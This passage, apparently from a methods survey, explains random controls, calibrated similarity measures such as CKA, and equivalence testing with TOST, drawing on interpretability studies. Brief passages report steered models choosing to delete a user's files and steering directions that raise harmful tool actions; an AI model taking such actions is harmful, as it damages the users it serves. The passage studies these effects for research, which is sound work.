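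Uneven activations can also make similarity scores too low. Jeong computed vectors for 21 emotions in twelve small models and compared the pattern of cosines among the emotions across models. Across five model families, the patterns correlated at 0.74 to 0.92, but the base version of Gemma-3 1B correlated at only about 0.20 with every other model.

This model's activations were extremely anisotropic (a score of 0.997), meaning they were concentrated around a common direction. Jeong considers such comparisons unreliable when anisotropy exceeds 0.95, and notes that rescaling a model's table of cosines does not help because it leaves the correlation unchanged. Jeong also describes this model's emotion geometry as immature, which would be a real difference. We can't tell from the figure of 0.20 which explanation is right.

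Two cases from 2024 show how the choice of random control can change a conclusion. The first comes from research on sensitive directions, which measures how much a model's predictions change when researchers move its activations a fixed distance in a given direction. Experiments on GPT-2 had suggested that sparse autoencoder errors were unusually harmful, because they changed the predictions far more than random moves of the same length. Other researchers then chose random directions that reflected the variances and correlations of real activations, and the errors no longer looked exceptional by comparison. The likely reason is that a uniformly random move goes mostly in directions along which activations hardly vary, and later layers may be insensitive to these.

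In the second case, a paper reported that language models arrange hierarchically related concepts, such as animals and mammals, in a distinctive pattern with many right angles. Critics repeated the analysis with random concepts and found much the same pattern. The analysis first transformed the space to equalise its variance in every direction, and after this step almost all concepts were perpendicular to each other, even joy and sadness.

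The original researchers replied with new results from stronger shuffled controls. They also argued that joy and sadness need not point in opposite directions, because some contexts make both words more likely. The random control was useful here because it showed that right angles alone were weak evidence for a meaningful hierarchy.

### Chance levels for whole representations

Measures that compare whole networks have their own chance levels, which are often far from zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* derives these levels for two common measures.

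For linear CKA, consider two networks whose activations are independent of each other, and suppose that every neuron has a variance of 1. The covariance between a neuron in one network and a neuron in the other is truly zero, but over n inputs the measured value will usually be slightly positive or negative. Its square averages 1/(n − 1). The numerator of CKA adds up these squares for all pairs of neurons, so positive and negative errors do not cancel. If the networks have d₁ and d₂ neurons, the sum averages

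d₁d₂ / (n − 1).

As width increases, the denominator of CKA grows more slowly than the numerator, so the chance level rises with the ratio of neurons to inputs. If both networks have d independent neurons of equal variance, the chance level on n inputs is close to d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.20 for networks with 256 neurons, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096.

This happens because random activations for different inputs are almost perpendicular when there are many more neurons than inputs. In both networks, each input then resembles only itself. CKA includes each input's similarity to itself, so it measures nearly the same pattern of similarities in both networks.

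CKA is also inflated when the networks are related. The paper analyses two networks that share part of their signal and proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, their measured CKA approaches 1 as they become wider, however weak the relation. For example, if CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited data, it would be about 0.85 with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 neurons. A reader might conclude that the networks are nearly the same, although unrelated networks would score 0.80 under the same conditions.

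Neighbour overlap has a much lower chance level. If two networks are unrelated, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one network has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being among its k nearest neighbours in the other, where n is the number of inputs. The average overlap is therefore k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, regardless of the networks' width.

In the paper's simulations with unrelated random data, projection-weighted CCA rose towards its maximum once there were about as many neurons as inputs, while RSA stayed near zero.

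Real neurons are correlated and have unequal variances, which lowers the chance level of CKA. Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average CKA over all random pairings of the inputs:

√(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1),

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios of the two tables of activations. If both ratios are 40, the chance level with 1,024 inputs is only 0.04, even if the layers have 4,096 neurons. Uneven variance thus has opposite effects on the two kinds of comparison. It makes cosines between unrelated directions larger, but it makes the CKA between unrelated networks smaller.

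Another solution is debiased CKA, which leaves out the comparisons of inputs with themselves and corrects for the sample size. This removes the inflated chance level, so the score averages zero over random pairings. Shi and colleagues show that its standard deviation for n inputs is √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs. A very weak relation can still pass the test, because a debiased CKA of only 0.01 would be seven standard deviations above chance.

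The evidence for a relation can become stronger even as the measured similarity falls. Shi and colleagues compared vision models with language models on sets of images and captions, counting ten neighbours per input. With 256 images, the median overlap was 0.091, or 2.3 times the chance level. With 16,384 images, it was 0.0085, less than a tenth as large but 14 times the chance level.

### Choosing the best pair of layers

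Researchers rarely know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so many compute a similarity score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 such pairs, and two with 32 layers each have 1,024.

The highest of many chance scores is higher than a typical one. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 144 would on average be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real gap is smaller. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves, without assuming independence, an upper limit on this gap that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of layer pairs.

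Larger models tend to be both deeper and wider. Greater width raises the score expected by chance, and searching over more layers raises it further. Raw scores could therefore increase with model size even if the models were not becoming more alike.

### Calibration by shuffling

The paper's remedy works with any similarity measure. The researcher first computes the real score s, then shuffles the inputs of one network at least 200 times and computes the score after each shuffle. The threshold τ is the value at the 95th percentile of all these scores, including the real one. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

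(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A perfect match still scores 1.

In the earlier example with a measured CKA of 0.85, the shuffled scores would vary little, so the threshold would be close to 0.80. The calibrated score would be (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, which is the CKA the two networks would have with unlimited data.

If the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the researcher has to repeat that search after each shuffle. She applies the same shuffle to every layer of one network, recomputes all the scores and keeps the highest. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because in simulations with unrelated networks the resulting scores still rose with the number of layers.

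Shuffling also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. If a dataset contains several sentences from each article, the sentences within an article are not independent, so the researcher has to use shuffles that preserve this grouping.

The paper applied the method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Earlier work had found that the similarity between vision and language models increases with the capability of the language model. The team recomputed the scores for 204 pairs of models on 1,024 images with captions, always taking the best pair of layers. They then correlated the scores with the language models' capability, before and after calibration:

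| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (one family of vision models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |

After calibration, the trend in neighbour overlap barely changed, while the trends in the other measures became much weaker or disappeared. A version of CKA that gives most weight to short distances showed no similarity, so the models seemed to share their neighbours but not the distances to them. The team found the same contrast between CKA and neighbour overlap when comparing language models with video models, although neighbour overlap increased clearly only for the larger video models.

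The paper therefore proposes an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are close to each other. It presents this as a weaker version of the Platonic hypothesis rather than a refutation of it.

The significance tests did not reveal this difference between the trends. All 204 pairs of models were significantly more similar than chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, and most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles. Someone who checked only whether each pair beat the random control would have concluded that the models were related on every measure.

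### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues argue that the CKA trend could have disappeared because of the calibration itself, which uses a single threshold for the best of many layer pairs. The chance level of neighbour overlap is the same for every pair of layers, but the chance level of CKA is higher for layers that use more dimensions. Repeating the search after each shuffle tends to select the layers with the highest chance level, so the threshold may come from different layers than the real score does.

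This can reverse a trend. In an invented example, a small model's highest CKA with some vision model is 0.30, and the highest chance level among its layers is 0.10, so its calibrated score is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.22. A larger model's highest CKA with the same vision model is 0.40, in a layer whose chance level is also 0.10, but another of its layers has a chance level of 0.28. This raises the threshold to about 0.28, so the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.28)/0.72 = 0.17. The larger model appears less similar, although calibrating its best layer alone would have given 0.33.

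To test this explanation, Shi and colleagues measured how the highest CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. They computed the rank correlation between size and CKA for each vision model and averaged the results:

| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
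| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In all four families, the threshold closely followed the highest chance level among the layers. The team could predict that level from each model's own activations, before comparing any models. The trend disappeared or reversed in the three families where the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. It remained in Pythia, where the raw score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of model size and the threshold by only 0.0063.

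When the team calibrated CKA at a fixed layer, either the middle or the last, the trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that convergence on the overall arrangement of inputs remains an open question. The result weakens the argument that calibration has ruled out such convergence, but it does not establish that the convergence occurs.

There are reasons to be cautious about this reply. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA comparisons included only three model sizes each, so the p-value for a trend within either family could not be lower than 1/6. Size, depth and width also increased together. For Pythia, the team had predicted that calibration would reduce the trend by at least 0.10, and it did not.

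Shi and colleagues attribute the problem to using one threshold for all layers, so they expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its sign when each pair of layers was calibrated before taking the maximum. This prediction also failed, as the trend still reversed, to −0.88. Their explanation therefore does not account for every reversal they observed.

Debiased CKA has a chance level of zero in every layer, so on their account calibration should hardly affect its trend. In their four families, calibration never moved the trend by more than 0.06. But in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the trend in unbiased CKA, which uses the same correction, fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. The results may be compatible, because the two papers used different sets of models, and one measured the trend across all the language models together while the other measured it within each family.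 Still, neither paper's explanation seems to cover both results.

The trends also depend on how researchers prepare the activations. Shi and colleagues measured the trends for BLOOMZ models at middle depth after subtracting the average shuffled score. With the preparation used in the original work on the Platonic hypothesis, the trends were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When they only scaled each activation vector to length one, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. At this depth, neighbour overlap was no more robust to the choice of preparation than CKA.

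Both sides of the dispute use calibration to measure how far the similarity between models exceeds chance and whether that excess grows. Even if they agreed on the procedure, a calibrated score above zero would be evidence only that the representations are related, because calibration does not provide an equivalence margin.

### Which errors random controls exclude

Random controls are still worth running, because they catch errors that would make any further comparison pointless. Shuffling the inputs shows how much similarity arises from the width of the networks and the size of the sample. Repeating the search over layers after each shuffle also includes the effect of choosing the best result. In the comparison of emotion vectors in the previous section, random directions showed how flexible the fitted rotation was.

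A random control can rule out an explanation for a high score only if it reproduces the conditions that explanation depends on. For example, a random vector with uniform variance cannot rule out that a high score comes from the uneven variance of activations, and a shuffled score from one fixed pair of layers cannot rule out that a high score comes from searching over 1,024 pairs. The control therefore has to go through the same preparation, fitting and selection as the real data.

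Shuffling destroys every connection between the two sets of activations, including trivial ones. Two networks that share only an encoding of sentence length will therefore beat a shuffled control. To rule out this explanation, researchers need matched controls, such as pairings of different sentences with the same length.

Untrained networks can control for similarity that comes from the inputs alone. In one simulation, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* fed the same random inputs to two unrelated networks with random weights. Raw CKA rose with width, while calibrated CKA stayed at zero. But these inputs were random noise, whereas real texts resemble one another to different degrees. Two untrained networks might both preserve some of that pattern and so beat a shuffled control without having learned anything.

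Random controls are also useful in steering experiments, where any large change to the activations may disrupt the model. Ferrara gave models a choice between two buttons. The text described one as relieving pain but deleting all of the user's files, and the other as connected to nothing. Qwen2.5-7B chose to delete the files in 3.5% of trials without steering, 48.0% with the pain direction, and 35.6% with a random direction of the same length. Most of the increase with the pain direction could therefore have come from disruption unrelated to pain.

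Without steering, the larger Qwen2.5-32B never deleted the files. It deleted them in 38.4% of trials with the pain direction, clearly more often than with any of three random directions, which reached at most 27.5%. But it deleted them in 52.0% of trials with the sadness direction. The random control made general disruption less likely to explain the whole effect, but it could not show that the effect was specific to pain.

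## How do two one-sided tests show practical equivalence?

Finding no significant difference between two representations doesn't show that they are equivalent, and neither does comparing a similarity score with chance. A study that is too small or too noisy can miss a real difference. For example, a small study might find no significant difference in how well two honesty directions sort the same texts, even if one direction sorts them better.

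### Why a non-significant difference is not evidence of equality

Two invented studies show the problem. Each compares the AUROC of two directions on a set of topics and tests the null hypothesis that the average difference is zero. The test statistic t is the average difference divided by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of topics.

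| Topics | Average difference | Standard deviation | t | t needed for significance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.06 | 1.7 | 3.2 | not significant |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 3.2 | 2.0 | significant |

The small study's best estimate is a difference of 0.05, which would matter for many purposes, but four topics are too few to distinguish it from zero. The large study detects a difference that hardly anyone would care about. A non-significant result should not count as evidence of equality, because a study with very little data can easily produce one even when the representations differ.

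Psychologists often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) looked at 108 articles from one journal that contained the words "no effect". In almost all of them, that conclusion was based on a non-significant result.

A test can show that a difference is smaller than the equivalence margin if its null hypothesis is that the difference is at least that large, which puts the burden of proof on the claim of equivalence. No test can show that the difference is exactly zero, because any finite dataset is also compatible with a tiny difference.

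### From drug trials to psychology

Statisticians developed this approach for drug trials. A company that wants to sell a generic drug may need to show that it delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the blood as the original does. In *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (1987), Schuirmann, who worked at the US Food and Drug Administration, examined how companies were showing this.

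The standard method at the time, the power approach, was meant to correct for small samples. Analysts tested the null hypothesis of no difference. They declared the drugs equivalent if the result was not significant and the test had an estimated chance of at least 80% of detecting a difference as large as the margin.

Schuirmann showed that this rule could penalise precision. In his example, the margin is 20 units and the observed difference is 10. The table also shows the result of TOST, the procedure he recommended instead.

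| Standard error | Power approach | TOST |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | equivalent | not shown to be equivalent |
| 2 | not shown to be equivalent | equivalent |

With a standard error of 2, the true difference is very unlikely to be as large as 20, so the evidence for equivalence is strong. But under the power approach we still can't conclude equivalence, because the study is now precise enough to show that the difference is not zero.

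The power approach also had an unpredictable error rate. Schuirmann calculated that it could wrongly declare equivalence up to 6% of the time in a study with about 12 subjects and up to 12% of the time in a much larger one, although many users believed the rate was at most 5%. TOST's error rate never exceeds the level the researcher chooses.

TOST is now the most common way to test whether two drugs are equivalent in this sense, according to *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* (Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud, 2014). Psychologists took it up much later. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* attributes their interest to the replication crisis, when researchers who failed to reproduce a published effect needed a way to show that any effect was small.

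Lakens applies TOST to a replication of a study that had reported that people judged moral questions more harshly after exposure to organic food. In the replication, which had 184 participants, the two groups' average judgments were 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. Lakens could reject a difference of 0.384 points or more in either direction (p = 0.004), which is more informative than reporting that the difference was not significant.

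### The two tests

Suppose a researcher has n paired differences, such as the AUROC of one direction minus that of another on each of n topics. The differences have average d̄ and standard deviation s. Let δ be the equivalence margin and μ the true average difference, which she would find if she could test unlimited topics of the same kind.

There are two ways for the representations to fail to be equivalent, and each has its own null hypothesis:

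H₀₁: μ ≤ −δ

H₀₂: μ ≥ δ

The corresponding test statistics measure how far the observed average is from each end of the margin, in standard errors:

t_L = (d̄ + δ) / (s/√n)

t_U = (d̄ − δ) / (s/√n)

The researcher compares t_L and t_U with a critical value c, which a t statistic with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds by chance 5% of the time. She rejects H₀₁ if t_L ≥ c and H₀₂ if t_U ≤ −c, and may declare equivalence only if she rejects both. The p-value of the whole procedure is the larger of the two p-values.

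The test assumes the differences are independent and roughly normally distributed. The margin doesn't have to be symmetric. Schuirmann also describes a version for ratios, which would suit a claim that two steering vectors have effects within 20% of each other. For this version, the researcher takes logarithms of the measurements and uses log 0.8 and log 1.2 as the ends of the margin.

Running several tests usually requires a correction, because each extra test is another opportunity for a false positive. TOST doesn't need one, because it declares equivalence only when both tests reject. Suppose the margin is 0.03 and the true difference is 0.04, so H₀₂ is true. To declare equivalence by mistake, the researcher would have to reject H₀₂, which happens at most 5% of the time. She would also have to reject H₀₁, and this second requirement cannot make the mistake more likely. Since μ cannot be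 both below −δ and above δ, only one null hypothesis can be true at a time, and the same argument applies to either one.

The same reasoning applies to claims that involve several measures. A researcher who claims equivalence on both AUROC and steering effects doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons if both have to pass. She does need a correction if she tests ten layers and reports whichever one passes, because any of the ten could have given her a false positive.

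One can carry out the same procedure with a confidence interval. Rearranging the two conditions gives

d̄ − c·s/√n ≥ −δ and d̄ + c·s/√n ≤ δ.

The left-hand sides are the ends of the 90% confidence interval for μ, so the representations pass exactly when this interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error rate, which leaves 5% outside the interval at each end. Requiring the 95% interval to lie inside the margin would lower the error rate to 2.5%.

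### A worked example

In this invented example, a researcher computes one honesty direction from each of two datasets and measures the AUROC of both on ten new topics. Before seeing the results, she decides that an average difference of less than 0.03 is negligible. The ten differences are

0.050, 0.025, 0.015, 0.015, 0.010, 0.004, −0.004, −0.005, −0.010 and −0.020.

Their average is 0.008 and their standard deviation is 0.02, so the standard error is 0.02/√10, or about 0.0063. An ordinary test of no difference gives t = 0.008/0.0063, or about 1.3, with a p-value of about 0.24, so she could conclude very little from this test alone.

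For TOST, the two statistics are

t_L = (0.008 + 0.03)/0.0063 ≈ 6.0

t_U = (0.008 − 0.03)/0.0063 ≈ −3.5.

With nine degrees of freedom, the critical value is 1.83. Both statistics are beyond it, so she can reject both null hypotheses. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.004 to 0.020, inside the margin, so the two directions are practically equivalent on this measure.

If she had chosen a margin of 0.015, the same data would not have been sufficient:

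| Margin | t_L | t_U | p-value of TOST | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 6.0 | −3.5 | 0.0035 | equivalent |
| 0.015 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 0.15 | not shown to be equivalent |

A claim of practical equivalence is therefore meaningless without its margin, and the margin needs a justification that does not depend on the result.

### Four possible outcomes

Researchers can run TOST alongside an ordinary test of no difference. The two tests have different null hypotheses, so four combinations of results are possible. The following invented cases all have ten paired differences and a margin of 0.03. The ordinary test finds a difference if the 95% confidence interval excludes zero, and TOST finds equivalence if the 90% confidence interval lies between −0.03 and 0.03.

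| Average difference | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | 0.0063 | −0.006 to 0.022 | −0.004 to 0.020 | equivalent |
| 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.022 to 0.058 | 0.025 to 0.055 | different |
| 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.005 to 0.019 | different and equivalent |
| 0.012 | 0.018 | −0.029 to 0.053 | −0.021 to 0.045 | undecided |

A result of "different and equivalent" means that the difference is real but negligible. Two learned representations will rarely be identical, so with enough data, a practically equivalent pair should usually produce this result.

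The undecided case has the same average difference, 0.012, but a much larger standard error. This makes the 90% interval wider than the whole margin, so even an observed difference of zero would not have passed. Someone who ran only the ordinary test would have found no significant difference and might have reported that the representations were the same.

In the table, the 90% interval for the outcome "different" begins at 0.025, so the true difference could still be smaller than the margin. Failing TOST therefore does not show that a difference is too large to neglect. To show that, researchers need an interval that lies entirely beyond the margin.

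### Linear and nonlinear probes

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) applies TOST to linear and nonlinear probes. The paper examines whether a language model's activations contain information about its errors beyond what can be inferred from its confidence. Confidence here is the highest probability the model gives to any possible next token.

Each probe reads the activations at one token and predicts whether the model's loss will be higher than expected. The loss is high when the model gave little probability to the token that came next. Carmichael estimates the expected loss from the model's confidence and the length of the activation vector. A probe's score is the rank correlation between its output and the loss, after removing what these two quantities explain. In the smallest GPT-2 model, this adjustment reduced the correlation for a linear probe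 from 0.514 to 0.289, so much of what the probe had detected was low confidence.

The linear probes scored only about 0.1 in some models. Either the information was missing, or these models encoded it in a form that a weighted sum of activations cannot recover. Carmichael therefore also trained nonlinear probes, which are small networks with a hidden layer, and compared the two kinds of probe under the same training settings.

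For each of ten models, Carmichael subtracted the linear probe's score from the nonlinear probe's score and averaged the difference over seeds. This gives ten paired differences, so the critical value is again 1.83. Averaging over seeds before testing matters because ten repeats on one model do not provide the same evidence as ten models.

Carmichael had found that switching among a model's three best layers changed the score by less than 0.015, and set the margin at twice that, 0.03 in either direction. The probes would count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the average difference lay between −0.03 and 0.03.

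Carmichael describes the outcome as a linearity result, meaning that a nonlinear probe finds little that a linear one misses. But the test covers only probes trained with matched settings. In a separate comparison, Carmichael tried 12 combinations of hidden-layer size, learning rate and training length for the nonlinear probes, chose the best on one set of texts and measured its score on another. These tuned probes did better than the linear probes in all ten models in that comparison:

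| Model | Linear probe | Tuned nonlinear probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.228 | 0.296 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 124M | 0.293 | 0.339 | 0.046 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.129 | 0.172 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.088 | 0.102 | 0.014 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.266 | 0.268 | 0.002 |

We can apply the same test to the tuned probes, using one layer for each of the ten models. The average gain is 0.036 and the standard deviation is 0.020, which gives a 90% interval of 0.024 to 0.047. The upper end is above the 0.03 margin, so the tuned probes fail the test. The 95% interval excludes zero, so this is another "different" result where the true difference might still be slightly below the margin.

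The interval is probably too narrow, because five of the ten models belong to the Qwen family and two to the Pythia family, and related models are not independent observations. Some of the gain may also come from tuning rather than nonlinearity, since tuning is reported only for the nonlinear probes.

This does not undermine Carmichael's main argument, which is that training has erased the information in some models. In the three such models with tuned probes, no score exceeded 0.172, while Carmichael puts the lower limit for models that kept the information at 0.21. The argument depends only on an upper limit on what nonlinear probes can find in these models, not on the two kinds of probe being equivalent.

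### What a pass means

If two representations pass TOST, their average difference on one measure is within a chosen bound, for inputs like those in the sample. The worked example covers only AUROC, with a bound of 0.03, so the directions could still have different effects when used for steering.

The bound also applies only to the average difference across topics. On one of the ten topics in the worked example, the AUROCs differed by 0.050, more than the margin, but the pair passed because differences of opposite sign partly cancelled. Differences can also cancel within a topic, so two directions can have equal AUROCs even though they make errors on different texts.

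The worked example and Carmichael's study both compare performance figures derived from representations. A pass on the test would therefore support the claim that one probe can replace the other for this task, but not the claim that both probes found the same representation.

Testing the representations themselves requires a measure computed from them, such as the cosine between two directions. The formulas above don't apply directly, because a cosine cannot exceed 1 and noise pushes it below 1 even when the underlying directions are identical. We therefore need a one-sided test of whether the cosine is too far below the cosine between repeated estimates of a single direction.

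The 5% error rate is the highest rate at which TOST would declare two representations equivalent when their true difference is at least as large as the margin. Like a p-value, it is not the probability that a particular conclusion is wrong.

### Alternatives to TOST

Sometimes only one direction of difference matters. If a researcher wants to replace a probe with one that needs less compute, she has to show that the new probe is not much worse, but it may be better. She can run just one of the two tests, called a non-inferiority test, which supports a weaker claim than equivalence.

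TOST can be too conservative when the data are imprecise. Hauck and Anderson proposed a more powerful test, whose p-value is the absolute difference between the two one-sided p-values. Schuirmann objected that this test can indicate equivalence on almost no evidence. If the one-sided p-values are 0.44 and 0.40, the data don't rule out a large difference in either direction, yet Hauck and Anderson's p-value is 0.04.

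For measures without a simple formula for the standard error, researchers can use the bootstrap. In the worked example, the researcher would draw ten topics at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and compute the average difference. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher would take the interval covering the middle 90% of the averages and compare it with the margin as before. The bootstrap does not assume normality, but its intervals tend to be too narrow when the sample is small. For the ten differences above, the interval would be roughly −0.002 to 0.018, compared with −0.004 to 0.020 from the t-distribution.

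A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference was before the study, and updates it with the data. This gives the probability that the true difference lies inside the margin. In the worked example, a standard prior that favours no particular average would give a probability of about 99.6% for a margin of 0.03 and about 85% for a margin of 0.015, though these figures depend on the prior. Lakens acknowledges that Bayesian methods can also test for the absence of an effect, but recommends equivalence tests partly because researchers can use them without changing their statistical philosophy.

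## How should the equivalence margin and the sample size be chosen?

In the worked example above, two honesty directions were equivalent with a margin of 0.03 in AUROC but not with a margin of 0.015. The right margin depends on how large a difference would matter, which cannot be determined from the data. Published studies have justified their margins in very different ways, some more convincing than others.

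### Margins based on seed noise

*Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (Habbati, Merlo and colleagues, 2026) studies machine unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model. The team made an image classifier forget one class of pictures at a time. The popular method SalUn changes only the weights that most affect the model's performance on the forgotten class. The team compared changing those weights with changing the same number of randomly chosen weights and with changing all the weights.

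None of the three versions still gave the forgotten label. To test whether the class was still recognisable inside the network, the team averaged the activations for five of its pictures and tried to identify other pictures of the class by their closeness to this average. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset, this worked for 93.2% of pictures after SalUn, 93.9% with random weights and 93.6% with all weights, compared with 41.5% in a model retrained without the class.

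The team set a margin of 5 percentage points in advance. This recovery score had a standard deviation of 3 to 4 points between seeds, so they reasoned that a difference within the margin would be indistinguishable from run-to-run noise. All three pairs passed TOST with p < 0.001.

However, they tested an average over ten classes, which varied by only 0.2 to 0.8 points between seeds, so the standard deviation of 3 to 4 points does not describe it. A difference of 3 points would have been well above the noise but still inside the margin. The conclusion doesn't depend on this, because the same data would have passed with a margin of 2.5 points. The largest difference was 0.6 points, and a p-value below 0.001 implies a standard error of at most about 1 point.

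The 52-point gap between the unlearned and retrained models better justifies the 5-point margin, because 5 points is small compared with a difference that clearly matters. This argument fails on CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes. The retrained model, which had never seen the class, scored 25.5% there, and the three unlearned versions scored between 25.5% and 27.4%. These differences are all smaller than the margin, so passing the test on this measure would mean little.

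Seed noise has some appeal as a standard, because someone who would accept any run of a training procedure has little reason to object to a difference no larger than those between runs. But the rule gives noisier methods wider margins. Suppose the accuracy of one probe varies by 1 point between seeds and that of another by 6 points. A replacement that loses 5 points would exceed the margin for the first probe and fall within it for the second, although the user loses the same amount of accuracy in both cases. Researchers could also make equivalence easier to claim by training their probes on less data.

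It is therefore better to base the margin on the consequences of a difference and to use seed noise to decide how many runs to do. For example, if a team monitors conversations that include 100 dishonest ones and can tolerate missing three more of them, the margin is 3 percentage points in the detection rate.

### Several margins side by side

In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained language models in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. The team compared the loss of models with five routing designs at three margins. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text. They also give the margins in perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which was about 34 for these models.

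| Margin in loss | Approximate margin in perplexity | Equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 5 of 10 |
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 10 of 10 |
| 0.05 | 1.6 | 10 of 10 |

Reporting several margins requires no statistical correction, because a pair's confidence interval determines its result at every margin. It also shows how much a conclusion depends on the chosen margin. Here the main result uses a margin of 0.03, and the interval for the most dissimilar pair ends at 0.030 to three decimal places.

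The argument for a margin of 0.03 is weak. Ternovtsii and Bilak compare it with a loss difference of 0.013 between two seeds of one design, and with the 0.033 advantage of a standard router that has over five times as many routing parameters. They treat that advantage as a real difference in quality, yet it is barely larger than the margin. Its 90% interval runs from 0.025 to 0.041, so the data don't show that the advantage exceeds the margin.

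The five designs are equivalent if a perplexity difference of 1 is negligible. A margin based on seed noise would have led to the opposite conclusion, because the designs' average perplexities span 0.60, five times the typical standard deviation between seeds (0.12).

### The tightest margin the data support

Instead of choosing a margin, researchers can report the smallest margin at which their test would find equivalence. This is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% confidence interval. The interval for the two honesty directions ran from −0.004 to 0.020, so their smallest margin is 0.020.

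Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, used this method to study whether language models can report changes to their own activations. On some trials Ferrara altered the activations, and on others nothing changed. The models' answers distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. The tightest margin depends on how much certainty one demands:

| Margin around 0.5, in AUROC | p-value of TOST |
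|---|---|
| 0.0015 | below 0.0001 |
| 0.00125 | below 0.01 |
| 0.0011 | below 0.05 |
| 0.0010 | 0.081 |

This removes the temptation to pick a convenient margin, and readers with different purposes can apply their own margins. But someone still has to judge whether the bound is small enough. That judgment is easy here because no monitoring scheme could use an advantage of a tenth of a percentage point.

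The bound is less secure than it appears from its p-values, because the software could not read many of the answers and Ferrara excluded those trials. Counting the unreadable answers as reports of no change would have moved the estimate of d′, another measure of discrimination, from 0.0039 to −0.1217. The confidence interval covers sampling error but not the choice of how to treat these answers.

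One of the two models behind the estimate also answered "no change" on almost every trial. Answers that hardly vary produce a narrow interval around chance, even if the model's other outputs carry information. In a separate analysis, this model's stated confidence distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647.

### A margin chosen after the results

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM* (unrelated to the PRISM preference dataset discussed earlier), computed directions that make a model more or less likely to propose harmful actions with software tools. They weighted the model's activations on each request by how often it responded with a harmful action. One direction used the model's own rates, and the other used rates from a copy compressed to 4 bits per weight. They then steered the original model with each direction.

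The two directions had a cosine of about 0.98 in all three models tested. A reviewer suggested a margin of 7 percentage points for the difference between their effects on behaviour after the team had seen those effects. All five comparisons passed. The table gives each effect as a change in the rate of harmful actions, in percentage points. The differences do not exactly equal one effect minus the other because some responses lacked a label.

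| Model and aim | Original model's labels | Compressed copy's labels | Difference | 98% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, increase | +76.5 | +78.2 | −1.5 | −4.1 to 4.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B, increase | +6.3 | +6.9 | −0.8 | −3.4 to 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, decrease | −6.0 | −5.6 | −0.3 | −1.1 to 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, increase | +19.7 | +17.9 | +1.6 | −1.3 to 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, decrease | −26.5 | −25.1 | −1.8 | −5.5 to 1.8 |

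Choosing the margin after seeing the results offers little protection against a false claim of equivalence, because researchers can always pick a margin just beyond the widest interval. Bonás and colleagues acknowledge this problem, calling their analysis exploratory and saying that nobody had independently established that 7 points is negligible.

The 7-point margin is clearly too wide for Ministral. Steering changed its rate of harmful actions by only about 6 points, so a direction with no effect would differ from the real one by less than the margin. For Qwen, the margin is less than a tenth of the effect. Even without a margin, the intervals show that Qwen's two effects are nearly equal in relative terms, while Ministral's effects in the "increase" condition could differ by about half their size.

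### Prompts, concepts, seeds or models?

A sample size is meaningful only if we know what the researchers counted. The unit of analysis should be whatever the claim generalises over. Researchers need many prompts to support a claim about how one trained model handles new prompts, many concepts for a claim about concepts in general, many seeds for a claim about a training procedure, and many models for a claim about language models.

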